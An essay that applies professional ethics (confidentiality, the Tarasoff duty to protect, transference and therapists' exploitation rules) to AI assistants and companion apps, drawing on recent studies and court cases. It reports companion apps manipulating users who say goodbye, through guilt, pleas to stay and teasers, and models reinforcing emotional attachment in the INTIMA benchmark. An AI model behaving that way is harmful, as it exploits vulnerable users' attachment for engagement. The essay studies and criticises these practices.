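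Some trials have found that AI helps people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who studied with an AI assistant later scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test than those who studied without one, and the benefit remained a week later. Students with AI were also more likely to break the rules on the first test, which may have inflated their scores. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a comparison of recent trials, reports that the gains went mainly to students who asked for explanations of concepts. Students who had the assistant write text for them lost their advantage once they had to work without the assistant.

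Other results lie in between. In a course on mathematical proofs, described in *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), 75 students with early access to an AI system earned slightly better homework marks than 78 without it, but did no better on an exam taken without AI. Their lecturer would have overestimated their progress from the homework marks alone. *StudentBench* (2026) reports equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring for the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools, in a trial with 2,383 students. Those AI tutors planned lessons and set practice problems, which an assistant does not usually do when asked for an answer.

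The trials suggest that people can learn from AI when they use it to think through a problem, and can become less capable when they use it to avoid thinking. An assistant that supplies a complete answer to every request makes it easy to avoid thinking. Most of the trials lasted weeks at most, and they tested school subjects. None shows whether people who consult an assistant after every quarrel get worse at settling quarrels themselves.

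### Is it paternalistic to withhold an answer?

Suppose an adult asks an assistant to solve an equation and gets a hint instead, so that he will benefit from working it out himself. He could fairly complain that he was treated as the surgeon Spence treated his patient Canterbury, because somebody decided what was best for him and withheld information to bring it about. Therapeutic privilege would not excuse this, since reading the solution to an equation harms nobody.

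This objection is right about a person who only wants the answer. A lawyer drafts her client's contract without making him learn contract law, and a man who wants his tax worked out has no obligation to get better at arithmetic. The objection is much weaker when the person wants to learn. A student who has enrolled in a maths course has asked to learn maths. A hint helps her do that, and a tutor who simply hands her the answers is neglecting what she came for.

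An assistant often cannot tell which of the two it has, but it can ask. It can also offer an answer and a hint, and mention that people who only take answers tend to do worse on their own later. This discloses the loss of skill as a doctor would disclose a material risk, and leaves the decision to the user. But a warning may not change much. Cheng and colleagues found that telling people a reply came from an AI did not reduce its influence on them. An assistant in a maths course could instead give hints first unless the student switched them off, which would steer her towards practice and still let her have the answer.

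The school and parents can reasonably make the choice for children, just as a teacher withholds the answers to homework. A teacher's paternalism is easier to defend than Spence's because it is meant to end once the pupil can judge for herself. A company might also withhold answers for profit, since hints make conversations longer and some companies make more money when people use their products more. Schools can guard against this by testing pupils without the tutor, because a tutor that merely prolongs homework will not improve those results.

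## When may a professional use or reveal what a client has confided?

A practitioner can help people only with what they tell her, and telling her the truth can be risky. Suppose the husband tells only his therapist that he has hidden $20,000 from his wife and that another company is secretly negotiating to buy his employer. Three separate rules limit what the therapist may do with this information.

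Confidentiality is a duty not to disclose. The therapist may not tell her client's wife about the money or mention it at dinner. If she wants a colleague's advice, the American Psychological Association's code requires her to leave out anything that could identify him, unless he agrees or she can't avoid disclosing it. Without his consent, she may disclose what he said only where the law requires it, or permits it for a valid purpose such as protecting someone from harm.

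Privilege is a right to keep evidence out of court. A professional code cannot override a court order, so confidentiality alone would not help the husband if his wife's lawyer called the therapist as a witness. Privilege usually lets him stop the therapist from testifying about what he told her. It covers only their conversation, so his wife's lawyer can still ask the bank for its records.

The third rule, which follows from the duty of loyalty, forbids a practitioner to use confidences for her own gain. If the therapist buys shares in the husband's company before the sale, she profits from what she learned in his treatment, even though she has told nobody.

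All three rules make it safer to talk. Without confidentiality, the husband might avoid therapy because of the stigma, or go but not mention the money. Without privilege, his divorce lawyer might have to advise him to stop going. If the therapist could trade on what she heard, he would have to consider what each fact was worth to her. Justice Clark, dissenting in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (Supreme Court of California, 1976), added that therapy works partly through the patient's trust, so a breach can ruin the treatment even after full disclosure. He cited a survey in which five out of seven people said they would be less likely to tell a psychiatrist everything without an assurance of confidentiality, though people may not act as they predict.

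### The duty to protect a threatened person

*Tarasoff* created the best-known exception to confidentiality. In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told Lawrence Moore, a psychologist at the university's hospital, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came back from a summer in Brazil. He did not name her, but Moore could easily have worked out that she was Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore decided, and two psychiatrists agreed, that Poddar should go to a mental hospital for observation, and Moore wrote to the campus police for help. The officers detained Poddar, found him rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. Moore's superior then had the police return the letter, ordered the copies and therapy notes destroyed, and told staff not to confine Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents. Poddar persuaded her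 brother to share a flat with him near her home, and on 27 October, shortly after her return, Poddar killed her.

This is her parents' account, and the judges had to decide only whether the parents would have a case if it were true. The therapists argued that they owed Tarasoff no duty because she was not their patient. Ordinarily nobody has a legal duty to control another person or to warn the people he threatens, but courts make an exception for someone who has a special relationship with the dangerous person or the potential victim. The majority held that a therapist's relationship with a patient was enough. A therapist who concludes, or by the standards of the profession should have concluded, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that could mean warning the victim, telling the police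 or taking other steps.

The majority did not want therapists to reveal threats routinely, because patients make many and carry out few. A therapist who has to reveal one should do it discreetly and protect as much of the patient's privacy as possible. The judges relied partly on a California statute that already removed the privilege when a therapist had to disclose a conversation to stop a dangerous patient from doing harm.

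The American Psychiatric Association and other professional bodies told the court that therapists who predicted violence were wrong more often than right. The majority replied that the lives warnings might save justified the risk of giving unnecessary ones. Justice Mosk would have limited the duty to therapists who had actually predicted violence, as Moore had. Justice Clark rejected the duty altogether and cited a group of 989 people whom psychiatrists had judged too dangerous for ordinary mental hospitals. In the year after a US Supreme Court decision led to their transfer to such hospitals, only seven did or threatened anything serious enough to be sent back.

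Other states have adopted different rules. According to *The Tarasoff Rule* (Johnson, Persad and Sisti, 2014), 23 had imposed a duty to warn or protect by statute by 2014, and about ten more had done so through court decisions. Eleven jurisdictions allowed therapists to warn but did not require it. Six states gave no guidance, so a therapist there risked a lawsuit from the victim if she kept quiet and from the patient if she spoke. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* mentions a psychiatrist who was held liable for breach of confidentiality after giving a warning. California now imposes only a duty to protect, as *No duty to warn in California* explains, so therapists there may choose something other than a warning if it would work better.

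### Do patients say less because of it?

Clark predicted that the duty would increase violence, because dangerous people would avoid treatment or hide their threats. Some surveys of therapists support him. In a 1978 survey, 25% reported that patients had become more reluctant to discuss violent thoughts, and in a 1993 survey, 60% thought patients were at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive information. Edwards (2011), in *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, warns that therapists had a reason to exaggerate because they wanted to be rid of the liability.

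In *Doing Their Duty*, Edwards (2014) compared homicide rates as states adopted these laws at different times and found that a mandatory duty raised the rate by 5%. If this is right, a rule meant to save lives causes many more deaths than it prevents. But the effect is surprisingly large. Edwards cites an estimate that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides in the United Kingdom. If the American share were similar, the laws would have had to cause about half as many killings as that whole group commits. Many states also adopted the laws in the 1980s, when crime was rising for reasons researchers still dispute, and comparing states may not fully separate the laws' effect from those other causes. Homicide rates also don't show whether any patient kept quiet. Clark's prediction is plausible, but nobody has established it.

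How a therapist gives a warning may matter as much as whether she gives one. Johnson and colleagues cite a study in which therapists who first discussed the warning with the patient reported that it did not harm the relationship, or even helped it. In the same study, warnings given without discussion damaged the relationship. Johnson and colleagues recommend asking the patient whether he means the threat, and telling him that the therapist will have to tell others if he does.

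### What companies do with what users type

An AI company's promise not to share conversations with advertisers protects confidentiality, but the company can still use those conversations for its own gain. OpenAI's advertisements can depend on the context of a conversation, so the husband might see one for a divorce lawyer after asking how to tell his wife he is leaving. The lawyer need not learn anything about him unless he clicks on it.

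How serious this is depends on which professional rule applies. The lawyers' rule forbids using a client's information to his disadvantage, but an advertisement for a lawyer he needs may do him no harm. Under English fiduciary law, whoever profited would still have to give up the profit unless the client had agreed after a full explanation. The psychologists' code requires them to refuse a role if a financial interest could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, so a therapist could hardly accept a fee from a divorce lawyer for each client she sent. The same concern would arise if advertising income influenced an AI assistant's answers. Novakovic (2025), in *Does your therapy bot really care about you?*, warns that companies could go further and build psychological profiles from therapy chats to target advertisements, or sell the data to insurers, but she names no company that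 does either.

By the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were also using consumers' conversations to train models unless the user switched this off. The closest professional equivalent is a published case study, for which a psychologist must disguise the client, get the client's written consent or have some other legal authority. Removing names from a conversation is only a partial disguise, because the husband's wife would still recognise the story of their marriage.

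Company staff may also read conversations. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that software scans what users write and trained reviewers examine flagged conversations in context, including patterns of behaviour over time. The reviewers' access is limited and subject to confidentiality requirements. A therapist who consults a colleague can usually leave out the client's name and most of his history, but OpenAI's reviewers need the history to judge the risk. Psychologists must also normally discuss the limits of confidentiality at the start of the relationship, whereas OpenAI has published its limits on a web page that the husband is unlikely to have read before typing.

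### Can a court read the conversation?

In *United States v. Heppner*, a man who had received a grand jury subpoena used Claude to prepare for his defence. FBI agents searching his home seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New York court finds that client chats with Claude are not privileged* (2026). His lawyers claimed that the documents were privileged because he had typed in what he had learned from them, was preparing to talk to them, and later gave them the results. But they conceded that they had not told him to use Claude, as Day on Torts' *No Privilege for AI* reports.

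Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled against him on 10 February 2026 and gave his reasons in writing a week later. Attorney-client privilege covers communications that are between a client and their lawyer, confidential, and made for the purpose of legal advice. Rakoff concluded that the documents did not meet at least two of these three conditions, and probably all three. Claude is not a lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on conversations and to disclose them to others, including government authorities. Rakoff also refused to treat the documents as work product, a separate protection for material prepared for a legal case.

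The ruling is narrower than much of the commentary suggests. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) rejects the claim that using AI automatically destroys privilege, because Rakoff applied ordinary principles to these particular facts. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), Rakoff left open whether privilege would apply if a lawyer told the client to use the system, or if the system was not publicly available. By contrast, a federal court in Michigan protected the ChatGPT material of a woman representing herself in a civil case, *Warner v. Gilbarco*. Fliegauf and Walsh-Rogalski (2026), in *Attorney-client privilege in the AI era*, still contrasted the two rulings in June. Both come from trial courts, so neither binds judges elsewhere.

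*AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner* (Curl and Kshirsagar, 2026) calls Rakoff's decision flawed and argues that it threatens the access to legal help that AI can provide. The concern is reasonable for people who cannot afford a lawyer, since they have the most reason to ask an assistant and no privileged adviser to ask instead, but Heppner had lawyers he could have asked.

Neither case was about therapy. Still, if other courts reason as Rakoff did, the husband can probably keep what he told his therapist about the $20,000 out of his divorce, but his wife's lawyer could use the same confession if he had typed it to an AI assistant.

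### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two family members at home and then six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's software had flagged Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account. Staff reviewed the account and OpenAI closed it, but the company did not tell the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that the company had not seen the "credible and imminent planning" that its rules then required for a referral. After the attack, OpenAI discovered that Van Rootselaar had opened a second account.

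OpenAI has since loosened those rules. According to O'Leary, a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI will refer the case, and the company would now report the account it closed in 2025. Under the policy it published in April 2026, OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others, and mental health experts help assess difficult cases. OpenAI treats self-harm differently. In 2025 it directed suicidal users to professional help instead of contacting the police, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. It may now notify a teenager's parents.

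DW reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police, and that British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026) reports that the province sued OpenAI in September. According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the province alleges that the reviewers had found a credible risk and recommended a referral, but that OpenAI's leadership overruled them. No court has tested this allegation, and the province is still demanding the chat logs. If the allegation is true, the case resembles *Tarasoff*, where a superior also overruled the person who had judged the danger, although in that case Moore had told the police.

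OpenAI's privacy policy for Canada allowed, but did not require, the company to contact the police. Canada's justice minister threatened new legislation after the attack. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, the law professor Michael Geist warned that compulsory reporting at a lower threshold could harm privacy, and compared it to asking Google to monitor emails and report on them. The Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911* presents a proposal for human reviewers to assess each case and refer only credible, specific and imminent threats. That would spare many innocent users, but requiring threats to be specific could exclude the vaguer warning signs that OpenAI now counts.

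### How many false alarms?

Lawyers for the victims' families allege that OpenAI kept quiet because reporting one such user would have meant reporting thousands, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Canada kiện OpenAI vì không báo cáo dấu hiệu vụ thảm sát*. Whether or not that was the motive, having to report so many users is a serious problem for any referral rule.

Suppose a company has 500 million users, and one in a million of them, or 500 people, will attempt a serious attack this year. Suppose its software flags 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless users. These numbers are invented, and the software is probably better than any that exists. It would flag 450 attackers and about 500,000 harmless people, so roughly one flag in 1,100 would be correct.

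A therapist with 50 clients a year and the same rate of false alarms would wrongly suspect a client about once every 20 years. If her clients were equally unlikely to attack anyone, her alarms would be no more reliable than the company's, but she would raise very few. She would also know the client and could talk to him before calling the police.

Human review helps a great deal. If reviewers cleared 99% of the harmless people and kept 90% of the attackers, the company would report 405 attackers and about 5,000 harmless people. The police would visit about 12 innocent users for every attacker, and 95 attackers would still go unreported. Reviewers would have to examine more than 1,300 accounts a day. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the 95 but also send police to more innocent people.

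The *Tarasoff* majority accepted false alarms because a warning harms the patient much less than death harms the victim. That reasoning may justify 12 mistaken visits for each attacker, if the visits prevent attacks. Sending police to 500,000 homes is harder to justify, and OpenAI has said that such visits can be distressing, according to Seek Your Sounds' *Tumbler Ridge school shooter ChatGPT account banned*. Frequent referrals could also discourage people from confiding in an assistant, including those who have told a chatbot something they have told no human. The evidence from therapy does not show how large that effect would be.

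An assistant could reduce false alarms by asking the user what he means, as Johnson and colleagues recommend therapists do. In its complaint, British Columbia criticises OpenAI's guidelines for advising ChatGPT to assume good intentions without asking the user to clarify them. An attacker could lie, so a reassuring answer should not be enough to rule out a threat. But a novelist could explain that the shooting is in his book before a stranger has to read his conversations.

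## Do people become attached to AI companions as clients do to therapists?

Some people who confide in an AI system fall in love with it. *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (Harvard Gazette, 2025) reports research by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School finding that about half the users of Replika, an AI companion app, have a romantic relationship with their companion. Professional ethics forbids therapists from having affairs with clients, partly because treatment produces attachments that a client does not fully understand and a therapist could exploit. A similar rule for AI companions makes sense only if users form comparable attachments and someone could exploit them.

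### Is it transference?

Suppose the husband has left his wife and stopped seeing his therapist. He talks every evening to an AI companion he has named Clara, and after two months he is in love with it. If he felt this way about his therapist, she might suspect transference from an earlier relationship. Because Clara is software, it is unclear whether his feelings for it also count as transference.

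Holohan and Fiske (2021), in *Like I'm Talking to a Real Person*, argue that people could develop transference towards a chatbot. They quote a user of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, who loved it, hoped to be friends with it forever, and was delighted that it had "remembered" to check in, which Woebot does automatically. They also imagine a patient who feels safe with a chatbot because it cannot judge her, but who comes to look down on it because it never criticises her. She may not realise that her contempt comes from her relationship with her mother, who judges her harshly and still has great authority over her.

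Nobody had studied transference towards chatbots when Holohan and Fiske wrote, and they leave open whether the bond is transference or something new that only resembles it. The Woebot user's affection does not show which it is, because people can grow fond of something that helps them without confusing it with a parent.

Transference can develop even when no one helps the client work through it. The social worker in *Simmons* did not help his client do so, and the court still held that she had developed transference. Clara does not notice the feeling or help the user trace its origin, as a therapist would in treatment, but this affects what happens to the feeling afterwards, not whether it is transference.

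A better reason for doubt is that the limits of therapy help bring out such feelings. The husband used to spend the day before each session worrying that his therapist would cancel. Holohan and Fiske note that a therapist's limited availability is often important to the treatment, whereas a chatbot is available at any hour. If Clara never cancels, his fear of being left may not surface until the service breaks down.

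Other theories explain the attachment without referring to a particular earlier relationship. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) draw on three in *INTIMA*. Parasocial theory, which dates from 1956, describes the one-sided bonds people form with media figures such as television presenters. According to attachment theory, people look for a dependable figure to comfort them, which suggests that anxious people will be especially drawn to a companion that is always there. The third draws on research that found people apply social rules to computers without thinking about it.

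The parasocial account doesn't fully fit Clara, because a television presenter cannot answer the viewer or remember what he said last week. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) propose that AI companions create a feeling of reciprocity by responding to what the user has just said, carrying over earlier conversations, and having a stable personality that seems to belong to somebody. A user can feel this reciprocity while knowing that the companion is artificial.

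Each of these accounts may be partly right. Transference attributes the attachment to the user's past, attachment theory to the user's habits of seeking comfort, and the reciprocity account largely to the product. Responsibility depends less on which account is right. Freud held the analyst responsible for transference-love because the treatment provokes it. A company that gives a companion a memory, a warm manner and a name also helps provoke its users' affection, whatever their childhoods contribute.

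### Attachment and dependency

Attachment to a companion is not necessarily harmful. Dependency is reliance that displaces a person's own judgment or other relationships. The husband can talk to Clara every evening and be attached to her without being dependent, as long as he still sees his friends and decides for himself whether to sign the divorce papers.

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, looked for signs of dependency in 114 transcripts donated for research by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI, another companion app. They excluded transcripts that consisted only of role-play. Annotators checked each message for 14 behaviours that earlier research had linked to "emotional overreliance", and separately for 35 kinds of harm. They found at least one of the behaviours in 63% of the transcripts and at least one harm in 12 transcripts (10.5%).

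The 63% figure overstates the problem. The 14 behaviours include telling the AI about one's private life, trusting its personal advice and treating it as a genuine companion, for instance by asking about its "life as a spy". Almost any therapy client would do the first two within a few sessions. Clearer signs of dependency were rarer. Users relied on the AI for emotional support in 16 transcripts, let it make emotional judgments for them in 13, and indicated that they had no need to talk to other people in five. Five transcripts contained 61% of all the messages that the annotators flagged.

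The harms included a woman telling her companion she felt guilty for not making more time for it. In another case, a man told Replika that his wife was cheating on him, and it responded by asking for his name. But the study cannot show that reliance caused such harms, and Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that it did. Their list of harms includes dependency and attachment, so reliance and harm partly overlap by definition. Half of the chat histories with usable dates covered a few hours at most, which is too short to show anyone becoming dependent.

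Namvarpour and colleagues used a language model to find Reddit users who were probably aged 13 to 17, and analysed 3,930 of their posts about relationships with AI chatbots. One user was giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. Another had a panic attack when the site was down. A third felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, despite knowing it was not real. Some had good experiences, such as a user who practised romantic conversations with an AI and then felt confident enough to confess to a crush.

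These accounts show what can happen but not how often it happens. The researchers' search favoured posts that mentioned attachment together with distress or social problems, and nobody verified the posters' ages. Teenagers who use a companion for a month and lose interest are unlikely to post about it.

### Does using a chatbot make people lonelier?

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week experiment with 981 adults, run by researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. Participants answered questionnaires about loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive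 use.

People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable than others who had started with similar scores. Although the experiment was randomised, the researchers did not randomise the time people spent, so this correlation does not show that heavy use harmed them. A participant whose best friend moved away in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. Dependence was low overall, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

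The comparisons between randomly assigned groups are better evidence of cause. Participants assigned to discuss personal topics became slightly lonelier than those who could choose any topic, but less dependent on the chatbot, which does not support the idea that intimacy simply increases dependence. Those who used either of the chatbot's voices were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, though this advantage faded with heavy use.

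Even these results are less reliable than they look, because Fang and colleagues adjusted them for time spent with the chatbot, which the assigned format affected. People with the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, and those who typed averaged 4.4. Adjusting for something the experiment changed can distort the comparison between groups.

Average loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the month. Every group used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. 71.5% of the participants had never used a companion app, and using ChatGPT for a few minutes a day is not much like the husband's evenings with Clara.

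There is also evidence that AI companions can relieve loneliness, largely because users feel heard. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) cites an earlier study that found this effect when people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. A week is too short to tell whether the relief lasts or whether people gradually see less of their friends. A better test would ask a random selection of heavy users to cut back for several months and compare them with heavy users who carried on as before.

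The evidence so far shows that some people, probably a minority, become dependent on AI companions, but it does not establish how much of their trouble the companions cause.

### Manipulative replies to a goodbye

A therapist who made a client feel guilty for going home at the end of the hour would be exploiting the client's attachment. De Freitas and colleagues tested whether companion apps do something similar. They had a language model play the user in 1,200 short chats, 200 on each of six apps, and end each chat with a goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether the app's reply was manipulative. They classed six tactics as manipulative, including suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, hinting at something he would miss, implying that he was hurting the companion, and refusing to let him go.

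On five of the apps, 37% of the replies used at least one manipulative tactic. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. That average excludes the sixth app, Flourish, a wellbeing app from a public benefit corporation. None of Flourish's 200 replies was manipulative.

The audit does not show that the companies planned this. Users write many of the characters on Character.AI, so a clingy reply there may come from the character's script. But the companies earn money from subscriptions, advertisements or in-app purchases, so they have a reason to practise engagement optimisation, which means designing or training a system so that people use it for longer or more often. Flourish shows that a company can avoid such replies.

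To test whether the tactics work, the researchers built their own companion and had 1,161 American adults chat with it for 15 minutes. Each participant then sent a goodbye and received one of six replies, chosen at random. They could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Average further messages |
|---|---|---|
| A polite farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
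| "I exist solely for you, remember?" and a plea to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A complaint that the user had not answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in role-play | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

Because the replies were assigned at random, the differences can be attributed to them. The hint of one more thing kept people talking out of curiosity, while the other replies tended to make them angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. In three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite about it, as if they might hurt the chatbot's feelings.

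Companions kept people in the conversation longest by hinting that there was one more thing. Only 4% of those who continued after the hint reacted negatively, compared with about a third of those who continued after the companion "grabbed" their arm. A company that relied on complaints to detect manipulation would therefore miss the most effective kind.

The effects were brief, and the researchers had paid people to talk to a chatbot they had not used before. The experiment does not show that manipulated users come back more often. In a later experiment by the same team, the tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app. Guilt had no measurable effect in a single chat, but it may affect people more after a year of use, as it seems to have affected the woman who apologised for neglecting her companion.

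### Do general-purpose assistants encourage attachment?

People also grow attached to assistants that nobody designed as companions. Kaffee and colleagues built INTIMA, a benchmark of 368 test messages, to measure how language models respond to such attachment. They identified 31 recurring themes in 53 detailed Reddit posts about AI companionship, such as loneliness, love and giving the AI a name, and had language models write messages on these themes. In one message, the user tells the model that it is the only one who truly understands them.

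A reply could reinforce companionship, for instance by flattering the user, claiming human feelings, prolonging the conversation or presenting the AI as better than people. It could maintain a boundary by refusing a human role, admitting the limits of a program or recommending friends or professional help. Many replies did both. Claude Sonnet 4, answering the message about being understood, said it was glad and then encouraged the user to look after their human relationships.

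Kaffee and colleagues tested four models from 2025 or earlier, and all reinforced companionship more than they maintained boundaries. The imbalance was greatest for Google's Gemma-3 and smallest for Microsoft's Phi-4. Replies that presented the AI as better than people were the rarest.

The models also differed in when they set boundaries. When users expressed love or friendship, Claude was the most likely to resist being treated as a person. When users revealed a vulnerability such as grief or loneliness, Claude set few boundaries, while OpenAI's o3-mini set more. Kaffee and colleagues conclude that models set weaker boundaries when users are most vulnerable, but o3-mini's results do not fit that conclusion well.

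A high score for reinforcing companionship does not prove harm, because a good therapist also tells a client that she is glad he feels understood, and asks a question that keeps him talking. Each INTIMA test consisted of a single reply, so the benchmark cannot detect a habit that develops over months. Another language model did all the scoring. The companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

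### When a company changes or withdraws a companion

When Replika removed erotic role-play from its app in 2023, users reacted with something like grief, according to De Freitas and colleagues. Nguyen and colleagues recount that when another companion app, Soulmate, closed down, some users described losing a relationship and reported anxiety and trouble sleeping.

The same thing can happen with a general-purpose assistant. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from the standard menu. Some users had become attached to GPT-4o's personality, and after a backlash OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. It has since announced the retirement of GPT-4o and other older models. In one of the posts that Namvarpour and colleagues analysed, a user compared an update to an unwanted breakup. In another, a user felt that a character had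 died because an update changed its personality.

Saving the old conversations does not necessarily help. Some users copied their chats to another account or service, but one thought a character rebuilt elsewhere would not feel like the same companion. The husband could keep all his conversations with Clara and still find that she sounded different.

A company cannot be expected to run every old model forever, particularly if a newer one is safer. Therapists also retire, and their clients may grieve. But a therapist has to prepare a client for the end of treatment where she can. An update can also change an AI companion's personality overnight, which does not happen with a therapist.

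A company can also profit from attachment by controlling access to the companion, even if the companion never says anything manipulative. One user in the Reddit posts kept renewing a subscription because losing access to the companion felt unbearable. OpenAI may just have been limiting its costs when it restored GPT-4o only for paying customers, but people who were attached to the model had to pay to keep using it.

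### How far does the comparison with therapy hold?

Clara encourages attachment much as a therapist does, by giving the husband its full attention. It can also give him far more attention, because a therapist offers an hour a week and Clara is available all night.

The disclosure is one-sided too, though it may not feel that way. In Fang and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT's text replies contained about as much apparent self-disclosure as the participants' own messages. If Clara describes a lonely childhood, the husband may feel that they have confided in each other, but the childhood is invented and he has learned nothing about the company that runs the app. He can also idealise Clara more easily than he could his therapist. The therapist might yawn, wear a ring or disagree with him about his wife, whereas he may be able to edit the traits he dislikes in Clara.

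The comparison between therapists and AI companions is weaker when it comes to purpose. A therapist uses a client's attachment to help him understand himself, and the treatment is supposed to end. A companion app offers company, with no planned end. That isn't necessarily a failing, because an adult who enjoys talking to an AI companion is no more a neglected patient than someone who enjoys novels. But it means that nobody is responsible for noticing when the attachment has begun to harm the user, and the company loses a customer if he recovers enough to stop.

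As far as anyone knows, Clara also has no desires. It cannot become lovesick after a divorce or hope to be named in the husband's will, so it lacks the motives that lead therapists into affairs with clients. The company, however, has a motive to keep him using the app. If the app sends him the message "I need you" when he tries to log off, he may feel much as he would if his therapist had said it, and the company can send the same message to every user who says goodbye.

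## What would the therapist's ban require of an AI companion?

A therapist may not exploit a client's attachment, because that attachment lets her take things from him that he would not otherwise give. Only the company that provides Clara, the husband's AI companion, stands to gain his time, money and data, so the ban makes sense only as a rule for the company. It would cover several practices, and the case for forbidding some of them is much stronger than for others.

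### Romance and payment

The psychologists' code forbids sex with current clients because it exploits feelings that the treatment helped to produce and ruins the treatment. The husband was never in treatment with Clara. He chose to download a romantic companion, and the app gave him what he chose. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025) cites a survey in which 88% of 145 Replika users called their chatbot their partner, so romance is hardly a hidden side effect of such apps. The therapist's rule gives no good reason to forbid romantic role-play to adults who ask for it.

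The rule does apply to AI when someone comes to it for help. If the husband asks a wellbeing app how to cope with his divorce and it starts to flirt, he loses the adviser he came for. Some characters on Character.AI present themselves as psychologists and therapists, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). To follow the rule, a designer would make such characters refuse romance with every user.

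On an app that openly offers romance, adults would have to turn the romance on themselves, and a supportive conversation would never drift into it. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) describes what can happen without these limits. Juliana Montoya was 13 when Character.AI's chatbots introduced her to sexual content she had not invited. In some of her early replies, she asked them to stop. She died by suicide in November 2023, and the company settled with her family in January 2026.

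Charging for companionship is not wrong in itself, since therapists charge too. But a therapist who raised her fee on learning that a client loved her would be exploiting him. Global Times' *New regulations reshaping how people interact with AI companions* interviews Lin Jing, a Chinese student who grew attached to a companion and spent several hundred yuan a month (100 yuan is about $15) to unlock more advanced interactions. She may well have thought it worth the money. Even so, if an app offers affection free for a month and then charges for it, users learn the price when they are least able to refuse. A designer could state the full price at the start, keep it steady for existing users, and never have the companion itself ask for money.

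### Goodbyes and jealousy

A therapist must end treatment that a client no longer needs. A company that makes AI companions has no obvious duty to turn away satisfied customers, but it can let them end a conversation. In experiments, De Freitas and colleagues found that pleas to stay keep people in a conversation even as they repeat that they want to leave, which is close to what the therapist's rule is meant to prevent.

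The company can easily delete the pleas, but its target may bring them back. Smith and colleagues report that Microsoft judges its companion chatbot XiaoIce by the number of conversational turns per session, which rose from five in the first version to 23 in the sixth. A model trained to lengthen conversations could learn to be clingy even if nobody scripted it. The designer would have to pick a different target, such as whether users say a month later that they are glad they spent the time.

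A therapist who told the husband that she felt lonely when he missed a session would be making him responsible for her feelings. Clara could have the same effect by saying she was lonely, and her claim would probably be false as well. If the husband gives up an evening with a friend because Clara sulks, only the company benefits. This weakens the possible defence that relationships without demands teach people nothing, although Smith and colleagues do argue that users miss the benefits of negotiating with a partner and making sacrifices for one, because chatbots ask so little of them.

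An adult might still want a jealous character in a story, just as people enjoy plays about jealousy. The designer could allow jealousy within the story but have the character stop acting jealous when the user mentions a real friend, wants to log off or tries to delete his account.

### Secrets, friends and endings

The husband has told Clara that he is afraid of being left. Suppose the app messages him just before his subscription lapses, saying "Please don't leave me too." A therapist who used a client's fear this way would be exploiting the client. The harm is at least as great here, because software can find a weakness in every user and choose when to use it. A designer who followed the therapist's ban would keep what users confide away from the systems that choose offers, advertisements and notifications.

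That protection also has to outlast the company. In October 2026, 40 attorneys general asked for safeguards in any sale of Character.AI's bankrupt parent, which holds private conversations about users' mental health and relationships. They warned that a buyer could reverse the restrictions the company had voluntarily placed on minors' use.

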